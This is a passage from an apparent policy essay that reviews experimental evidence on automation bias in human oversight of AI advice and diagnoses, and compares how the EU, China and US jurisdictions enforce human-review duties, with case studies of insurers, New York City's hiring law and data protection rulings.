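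The physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

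In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the answer-first method with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches medical literature and cites its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

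Physicians adopted CORA's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. Whether they kept a correct answer depended heavily on the citations. They did so in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so wrong answers that looked well sourced may also have concerned harder questions. Still, the result counts against the hope that citations will help overseers catch mistakes, because the physicians checked the sources and some sources misled them.

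The published counts also show how the physicians performed as overseers of CORA:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA's help improved the physicians' answers, but CORA alone would have done better still, with 644 of the 736 decisions right, or 87.5%. The physicians caught 34% of its wrong answers but ended up with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. At that rate of false overrides, they would have needed to catch 73% of its wrong answers to match CORA's accuracy.

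This comparison is a little unfair to them. They had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and the questions came from published collections that the underlying model may have been trained on. A real patient can also tell a doctor things that a multiple-choice question doesn't include.

An experiment with programmers comes closer to measuring omission errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, so nothing warned the participants. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

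Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often it was the wrong check. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

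An auditor who looked only at the activity logs would have seen people diligently testing code in nearly every case. Auditors can use time stamps and clicks to catch an overseer who does nothing, but these records are little help in spotting one who checks the wrong thing.

### Whether human overseers prevent discrimination

Lawmakers often justify human oversight as protection against discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants for interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI.

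For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations chose mostly White applicants 49% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White applicants. When the AI's bias was more moderate, and modelled partly on real systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

Participants who followed the AI were not choosing worse applicants. With four equally good CVs and one minute for each, a recommendation is a reasonable tiebreaker. Each participant also saw the most extreme bias in only one list, which made the pattern hard to notice. I read the experiment more as evidence that case-by-case review is a poor way to detect discrimination between groups than as evidence of carelessness.

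A manager who approves ranked lists one at a time has the same problem, because a bias against applicants over fifty may be visible only across many lists.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying loans, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

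A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

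Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. Both descriptions are partly right, because a professional who mostly ignores a biased grade can still be influenced by it in a few close cases. Fewer women get jobs if thousands of professionals are influenced in the same way.

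In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The oversight clauses in all three jurisdictions contain little such guidance.

### When people reject good advice and when they catch bad advice

Under-reliance, or rejecting an AI's correct advice, can be as strong as automation bias. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their minds in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When the AI was wrong, they kept 86% of their right answers. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy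 by about one percentage point.

Physicians in the same specialty adopted correct advice 10% of the time in one study and 64% in the other. The tasks may explain much of the difference. An experienced dermatologist who has looked at thousands of moles may see little reason to defer to a program's label, while a written answer with sources gives her something to evaluate. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, found the opposite problem. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less.

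The best-known success for human oversight comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Software shows them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

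Unlike the people in most experiments, the call workers did this work every day and could form a view of the case without the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A hiring manager who sees only a ranked list has neither advantage.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology in which wrong AI advice rarely led to harm. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%), and the result met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error in only 12 of them. Harm was rare partly because the AI made few errors, so the trial doesn't prove that the pathologists were good at resisting wrong advice.

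*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations outperformed the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and did worse when the AI was more accurate. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, before many current systems existed, but CORA's physicians fit the same pattern. A trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), fits it too. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone.

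For lawmakers, this result is uncomfortable, because it suggests that oversight will add less accuracy as software improves.

### What trials found for each remedy

The simplest remedy is to warn people, which is roughly what a literal reading of the AI Act's automation bias clause requires. The European professionals were explicitly warned about the generic AI but followed that AI as readily as the fair one. The programmers knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and still missed most hidden defects. In the CV experiment, people who rated the recommendations as poor were still influenced by some of them. The University of Washington (2025) said that awareness of bias in that experiment was not strong enough to cancel it out. None of these studies compared warned and unwarned participants who saw the same AI, so warnings may have helped a little, but they clearly weren't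 sufficient.

Training has a similar record. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the course prevented a larger drop. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) did compare trained and untrained students in a flight simulation, and found that training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested similar training on professional pilots and found no effect.

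Practice with feedback looks more promising than a course. After their first three tasks, the programmers learned which of their solutions had failed. Their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51% because they chose better checks, rather than running more of them. However, Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that continued without feedback, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the tasks or a suspicion, which one participant voiced, that the researchers had set traps. An employer could test the effect of feedback properly by using the forced-error mode that Spain's AI agency recommends and telling only half of its reviewers what they had missed.

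Explanations can help when the AI is mostly right. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored an average of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

Explanations help much less when the AI's advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With visual explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant. In another experiment, described in an article in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

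Better displays have also had disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A provider could easily present the time saved and the higher confidence as evidence of better oversight.

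Adding a second reviewer, which Article 14(5) relies on for face matches, seems the most intuitive remedy. How much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same false matches. If each misses 60% of false matches independently of the other, only 36% will get past both, but if both miss the same difficult ones, the second reviewer adds almost nothing.

The aviation experiments suggest that people who work together often share their mistakes. Among both students and professional pilots, crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. The two crew members saw the same displays and could talk to each other. Two stewards who judged the photos without seeing the system's match or each other's answers might do better.

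Judging a case before seeing the AI's output reduces over-reliance more effectively than reading explanations does. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that interrupt quick agreement, including one that made people answer first and one that made them wait for the AI's advice. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that chose software by user satisfaction would probably not choose them.

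People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may become attached to their first answer. The dermatologists who classified lesions had to answer first, and when they were wrong they rejected nearly all the correct advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, clinicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The best order may therefore depend on which mistake is worse. A Chinese judge who sentences a thief should probably form a view before reading the software's draft, because a wrong sentence is hard to undo and the rule is meant to preserve her independent judgement. For a scan that might show cancer, ignoring a correct warning could be worse than investigating a false one.

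Many complaints about oversight concern haste, but giving people more time is the remedy with the least evidence behind it. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, however. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) varied the time directly, giving online participants between ten and 25 seconds to predict students' results with an AI's help. Those with more time departed from its wrong predictions more often.

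The 25-second figure does not show how long a manager needs to review 200 applications. The experiments suggest that extra time helps only people who have something useful to do with it. A manager with an hour could check the ranking properly if she had the CVs and a clear list of job requirements, but an extra hour with only the scores would not tell her why applicant 140 came out badly.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight policies

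In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a more radical conclusion from evidence of this kind. He examined 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot do what the policies expect of them. By assuming that people can, he argued, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all.

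Suppose a welfare agency wants software that predicts fraud, and critics show that it often flags innocent families. The agency can reply that a caseworker makes the final decision. That answers the objection politically, even if the caseworker approves almost everything the software flags. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the agency can blame the caseworker for not intervening, although others chose the software and set her workload.

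Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. The researchers who ran the CV experiment argue in a Brookings article that rules calling for humans in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately spot and correct an AI's bias.

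The main reply is that oversight works under some conditions and fails under others, so lawmakers should specify the conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. The Allegheny call workers met all three conditions, since they had information from outside the system, knew their job and could overrule the score. In the CV experiment, the main error was a pattern across applicants that even an excellent recruiter could not have detected from one list.

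Green could accept this and still object that few policies check whether the conditions hold. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, took a position close to Green's while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. The final Act requires providers to test their systems but doesn't clearly require tests with human overseers.

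Green's argument is most persuasive against rules, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, that remove other protections once a human is involved. It is weaker against Article 14 of the AI Act, because the provider must also meet duties on data quality, accuracy and risk management, even if the overseer is ineffective. An agency may still want a person involved so that families can explain their situation, but it should give that as the reason rather than claim that the person catches the software's mistakes.

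### How far the results apply to real work

Most experiments contain far more errors than ordinary work. In the Pakistani trial, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for one group, and two thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect. The pathology AI, by contrast, was wrong in about one case in 44. People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred. Laboratory catch rates may therefore overstate how many errors people would catch in an office where the software is nearly always right.

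The programmers' results suggest the same thing. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but in real work a reviewer may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors.

Other differences make laboratory results too pessimistic. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. A doctor who could harm a patient has more reason to be careful, and she can examine the patient again or ask a colleague. Many participants in hiring experiments have never hired anyone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their jobs.

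These findings are harder to apply to newer systems. The physicians in Pakistan worked with GPT-4o, and CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, both now old models. A better model gives wrong advice less often, which helps patients even if doctors never check it. But the errors that remain may be the ones that look most convincing, and the experiments don't show how often people catch those. An AI agent that completes a week's work overnight also gives its overseer far more to check than a short Python function does, and no trial so far has followed such an overseer for months.

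## How organisations apply and authorities enforce the duties

A reviewer who disagrees with the AI at work can annoy a supervisor, fall behind on the day's files or even lose her job, risks that people in an experiment don't face. Some of the best-known examples come from US health insurers, although much of the evidence is press reports and allegations that no court has yet tested at trial.

### How a required review becomes a signature

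*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, rejected patients' claims without opening their files. The report drew on internal documents and former executives, and one former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The doctors worked with software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) repeats the report's main figures, which are that doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

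At that speed, all 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. If she worked eight hours a day for 21 days and did nothing else, she had about ten seconds for each claim. ProPublica, which published the original report, and Clarkson, a law firm suing Cigna, concluded that doctors could have worked this fast only by confirming the software's decisions in bulk.

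Cigna disputes this account. It called the report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025 a federal court in California let a class action against the company proceed. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so the ruling does not establish that they are true.

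Many of the refusals may have been correct, and a doctor might add little by reading the file when a diagnosis clearly doesn't justify a test. But the plaintiffs also complain that Cigna's policies promised a decision by a medical director, and a patient who relied on that promise didn't get the kind of decision it described. California's later ban on refusals by software alone requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, which takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

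The allegations against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concern targets and discipline more than speed. Its nH Predict tool projects how many days of care a patient will need, for example in a rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

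For a 20-day projection, 1% is about five hours, so a case manager who thought a patient needed two more days would miss the goal by a wide margin. If the goal applied to an average across patients, she could meet it only by sending another patient home early. Either way, she would have a strong reason not to override the tool, even if she had formal permission to do so.

The lawsuit also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, whether or not the patients needed more care. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* attributes this allegation to the complaint, which cites STAT, so the article is not an independent source. Two of the plaintiffs' claims survived the company's attempt to have the case dismissed.

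The plaintiffs may soon be able to prove more. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge fully or partly granted their document requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group was still contesting the case in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 4 September 2026.

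*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts that presented the lawsuit as breaking news and said the tool had a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the complaint, which counts refusals that patients overturned on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower. A high reversal rate would still be a good reason to ask what the first reviewer looked at.

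Reviews can become a formality in public offices too, where nobody profits from a refusal. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The reasons it gave included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

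The software probably wasn't right that often, since it used a short questionnaire to predict something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the legal basis in 2018 because the government had set the rules by regulation instead of statute, so the ruling didn't settle whether the clerks' review was adequate. The profiling ended the following year.

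The Polish clerks could change a result, and UnitedHealth describes its tool as guidance that staff need not follow. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act will require deployers to give overseers the authority they need. An employer that grants this authority in a job description but punishes people for using it would probably be in breach, but an inspector would have to check performance reviews and dismissals to detect the punishment.

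### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer's duties under the law depend on how much its managers rely on software, and employers judge this for themselves. Two employers can use the same ranking tool and have different duties because one gives the score more weight than the other.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a check of compliance with the law five months after it took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found published bias audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices telling applicants about an automated tool for 13 (about 3%).

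Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that their managers' judgement counted for more than the score, or sent the notice by email. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this situation, in which an investigator can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad audit results. The maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day comes to $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a bad result might risk the fine rather than publish evidence that plaintiffs could use. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the conventional warning level for discrimination in US hiring. That could mean most tools were fair by this measure, or that employers with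 worse figures kept them private.

The 2024 figures are old, but a later audit also found problems with enforcement. The New York State Comptroller examined the work of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

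The department relied on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that it received only two during the period. That number is poor evidence that employers complied, because an applicant who never got a notice has no reason to suspect that software ranked her. Calling the city may not have helped either. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the 311 hotline, staff misdirected 75% of them.

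In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first". The city's technology office could have helped, but the state auditors found that the department had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook.

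The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It will also interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector who watches a manager work through a ranked list can see whether she opens any CVs, which a published bias audit does not show.

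Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, who took over as DCWP commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms. One platform also agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 workers whose accounts it had allegedly closed without good reason. These cases concern fees, pay and account closures, not the AI hiring law.

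By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) counted algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their hiring tools. A City Council bill from May would create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. More inspectors would help, but they would still have to disprove an employer's claim that its managers don't rely heavily on the score.

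### What US agencies have disclosed

Federal agencies also largely decide for themselves which of their systems fall under memorandum M-25-21. In 2025 FedScoop found that agencies differed widely in how much they did to determine whether a use was high-impact. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, but not all replied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

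The Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed the most, filling in nine compliance fields for each of 90 high-impact uses in operation, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. If the department actually stopped using those four systems, the rule worked as intended, since an agency must stop a use that doesn't comply.

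NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updated inventories when FedScoop published its report.

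Homeland Security's missing update was probably the most serious. The department's agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but all agencies had known the deadline for a year, and the Biden administration had set similar practices in March 2024. Some of these agencies may have caught up since April.

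Some agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well be right, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassification removes every minimum practice at once, including human oversight, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a waiver, which can remove a single practice.

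Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop identified one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant no waiver should have been needed. People can therefore learn very little so far from the public register of waivers about which safeguards agencies have dropped.

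Even the 90 completed entries from Veterans Affairs don't show that human review works there. An agency can truthfully report that it trains its doctors and has a fail-safe without knowing how often those doctors correct the software.

### Enforcement in the EU and China

Article 14 of the AI Act has no enforcement record, and nobody can yet have breached Article 26(2), because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews reports the researcher Cornelia Kutterer's advice that companies can take cues from the GDPR, which already requires human intervention in some automated decisions. The decisions of data protection authorities are therefore the best available guide to what European inspectors might ask for.

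Authorities can most easily establish a breach when a company gives people no proper way to reach a human, because they can ask for the procedure and find that there isn't one. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company, €2.6 million and ordered it to let riders obtain human intervention and contest its algorithms' decisions, including those that excluded them from work. In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, partly because these safeguards were still missing.

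Missing explanations are also fairly easy to prove. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why software had refused a credit card to a man with a high income and a good credit record. When he asked, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring.

An Austrian case bears more directly on nominal review. The public employment service planned to use software that sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. The data protection authority banned it in 2020, but a court lifted the ban later that year, reasoning that advisers would make the final decision and that guidelines and training would keep them from simply adopting the software's result. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment in December 2023. Following SCHUFA, it asked how strongly the software's forecast would determine what the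 advisers did.

An authority cannot answer that question from guidelines and training records alone. It would need to compare the forecasts with the advisers' decisions, which it can do only once the software is in use. Before then, it can ask for the data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for some uses of personal data. Under the European authorities' guidelines, organisations should record in this assessment how much a human contributes to a decision and at what stage. In the Amsterdam case, Uber did not describe its reviewers' work convincingly enough, which suggests why an organisation should write this down early.

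Chinese authorities have acted against far more AI products, but often for reasons other than human oversight. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant products. The campaign's targets included services that hadn't completed the required registration, apps for making fake nude images, and AI-generated content without labels. Officials can detect many of these failures by checking a register or opening the app, but they need access to a lender's files to find out whether a person reconsidered a loan refusal.

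The campaign figures therefore don't show how the CAC treats missing human intervention. Chinese regulators also summon companies for talks and order corrections, and the public may never learn the details. The companion rules that require providers to intervene in a crisis have applied only since July 2026, so cases under them may still be in progress.

### Records an inspector could ask for

Inspectors can rarely watch the original review, so they have to rely on records of it. An organisation can produce most of the usual records without a real review, sometimes without intending to deceive anyone. The table lists the main records and a check that would make each one harder to fake.

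| Record | What it should show | How it can arise without real review | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and training records | The reviewer has the knowledge and authority to disagree | Staff click through a course; the named manager never sees a file | Performance reviews of people who overrode the system |
| Time stamps | How long the reviewer spent on each case | Files stay open on the screen while she does something else | Number of cases compared with paid hours |
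| Written reasons | The reviewer considered this particular case | She picks a phrase from a menu, or a language model writes the note | Facts in the note that the system's output did not contain |
| Override rate | Reviewers sometimes disagree | Managers set a quota and staff change a few borderline results | Whether the changed results were wrong |
| Second signature | Two people checked the case | The second person countersigns the first one's decision | Whether the second person recorded a decision before seeing the first |
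| Appeal results | The organisation corrects its mistakes | Few people know that they can appeal | A random sample of cases that nobody appealed |
| Impact assessment or inventory | The organisation knows what its reviewers do | It describes the planned process, or labels the system low-risk | A demonstration by the staff who use the system |

Comparing the number of cases with reviewers' paid hours takes the least work of these checks. If a department refused 300,000 claims using 100 hours of doctors' time, an inspector could conclude without opening a file that the doctors hadn't read them. The check is less useful when the numbers are less extreme. A recruiter who had an average of two minutes per application could have read each CV quickly or spent the whole time on ten of them.

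A quota for overrides would be worse than a record with no overrides. A manager who must change 2% of results to look independent may reject someone the software ranked correctly. An authority that treats a low override rate as suspicious should therefore avoid announcing a rate it considers acceptable.

The most useful documents may be those the organisation wrote for another purpose. Management reports would include a target of staying within 1% of a projection, and an employee's personnel file would include a warning for missing it. Companies have less reason to make these documents look good to a regulator, though they may resist handing them over. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs needed a court order, which came more than two years after they sued.

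An inspector could also test reviewers directly by taking twenty old cases, hiding the software's output, and asking the reviewer who signed them to decide again. The reviewer might reasonably reach a different result in a few close cases. But if the reviewer couldn't say which documents she would normally open, or didn't know how to find them, her signature on the original decisions would be hard to defend. The inspector should choose the reviewer from the logs, since the company would probably send its best one.

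## Whether the three systems are converging

An inspector in Milan, Shanghai or New York could ask reviewers to decide twenty old cases again and compare the results, even though the local laws differ. Most claims that AI rules are converging rest on weaker evidence, usually similar wording in different documents.

The three systems could converge in wording, in duties or in results. They converge in wording when lawmakers use similar phrases, such as "human oversight" or "final say". They converge in duties when the same kind of organisation must do the same thing in the same situation and faces a consequence if it does not. They converge in results when people in the same position get similar protection.

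Anyone who can read the texts can check whether their wording is similar, though translation can hide differences. To show that the duties match, researchers have to compare who owes them, what triggers them and what happens after a breach. Showing that the results match requires data from workplaces. In one possible test, which nobody seems to have run, researchers would give similar employers in China, the EU and the US the same 500 job applications, including ten that the software had wrongly ranked low, and count how many of those errors the managers corrected.

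Convergence also means becoming more alike over time. The similarity between Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law dates from 2021, so it does not show that the two systems are getting closer now.

### One ranking under five sets of rules

Suppose software ranks 500 applicants for a job at a private company. The manager understands the tool and could change the ranking, but looks only at the scores and approves the top 20. The other 480, including applicant 140, receive rejections.

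| Place | In force in December 2026 | Later | What applicant 140 can demand | What the case depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR: the employer needs a legal ground for a solely automated rejection | AI Act, 2 December 2027: the provider enables oversight; the employer appoints a competent overseer and informs applicants | Now, an explanation, plus a human review if the employer relied on a contract or consent; later, an explanation even after a real review | What the manager did, which the employer must be able to show |
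| China | Personal Information Protection Law: the employer assesses the impact beforehand and answers requests | Perhaps a general AI law, with no date | An explanation, and a decision not made by software alone | Whether the manager's approval counts as a human decision |
| New York City | Local Law 144: an independent bias audit and advance notice | A pending bill would create an AI oversight office | Notice, and information about the tool's data; no review | How much weight the ranking had |
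| California | Employment rules: the employer must not discriminate through the tool | Privacy rules, 1 January 2027: notice and an explanation | Now, a remedy for discrimination; from January, also the explanation, but often no review | Discrimination now; from January, also whether the manager analysed more than the scores |
| Colorado | Uncertain: the 2024 text was due to start on 30 June 2026, but legislators planned to rewrite it first | Depends on the rewrite | Under the 2024 text, reasons, correction of wrong data and an appeal | Whether the ranking could alter the outcome |

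In Milan, applicant 140 would argue that the manager's approval was a token gesture. She would have a good chance, because under the European guidelines a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. If she succeeded, the employer would need to rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions. Under the guidelines, a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 500 has a much weaker case, because a recruiter spending two minutes on each could read them all in about two working days.

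If no exception applies, the rejection was unlawful. But only the employer has the logs, and when she asks for an explanation, it may reply that a manager made the decision.

The AI Act will help with this from December 2027, because Article 86 covers decisions a person based on the software's output. However, the exemption for designs already on the market seems to cover the employer's duties as well as the provider's, since Article 111(2) refers to "operators", which includes deployers. An applicant rejected in 2029 on the basis of output from a tool unchanged since 2027 might therefore have no right to that explanation.

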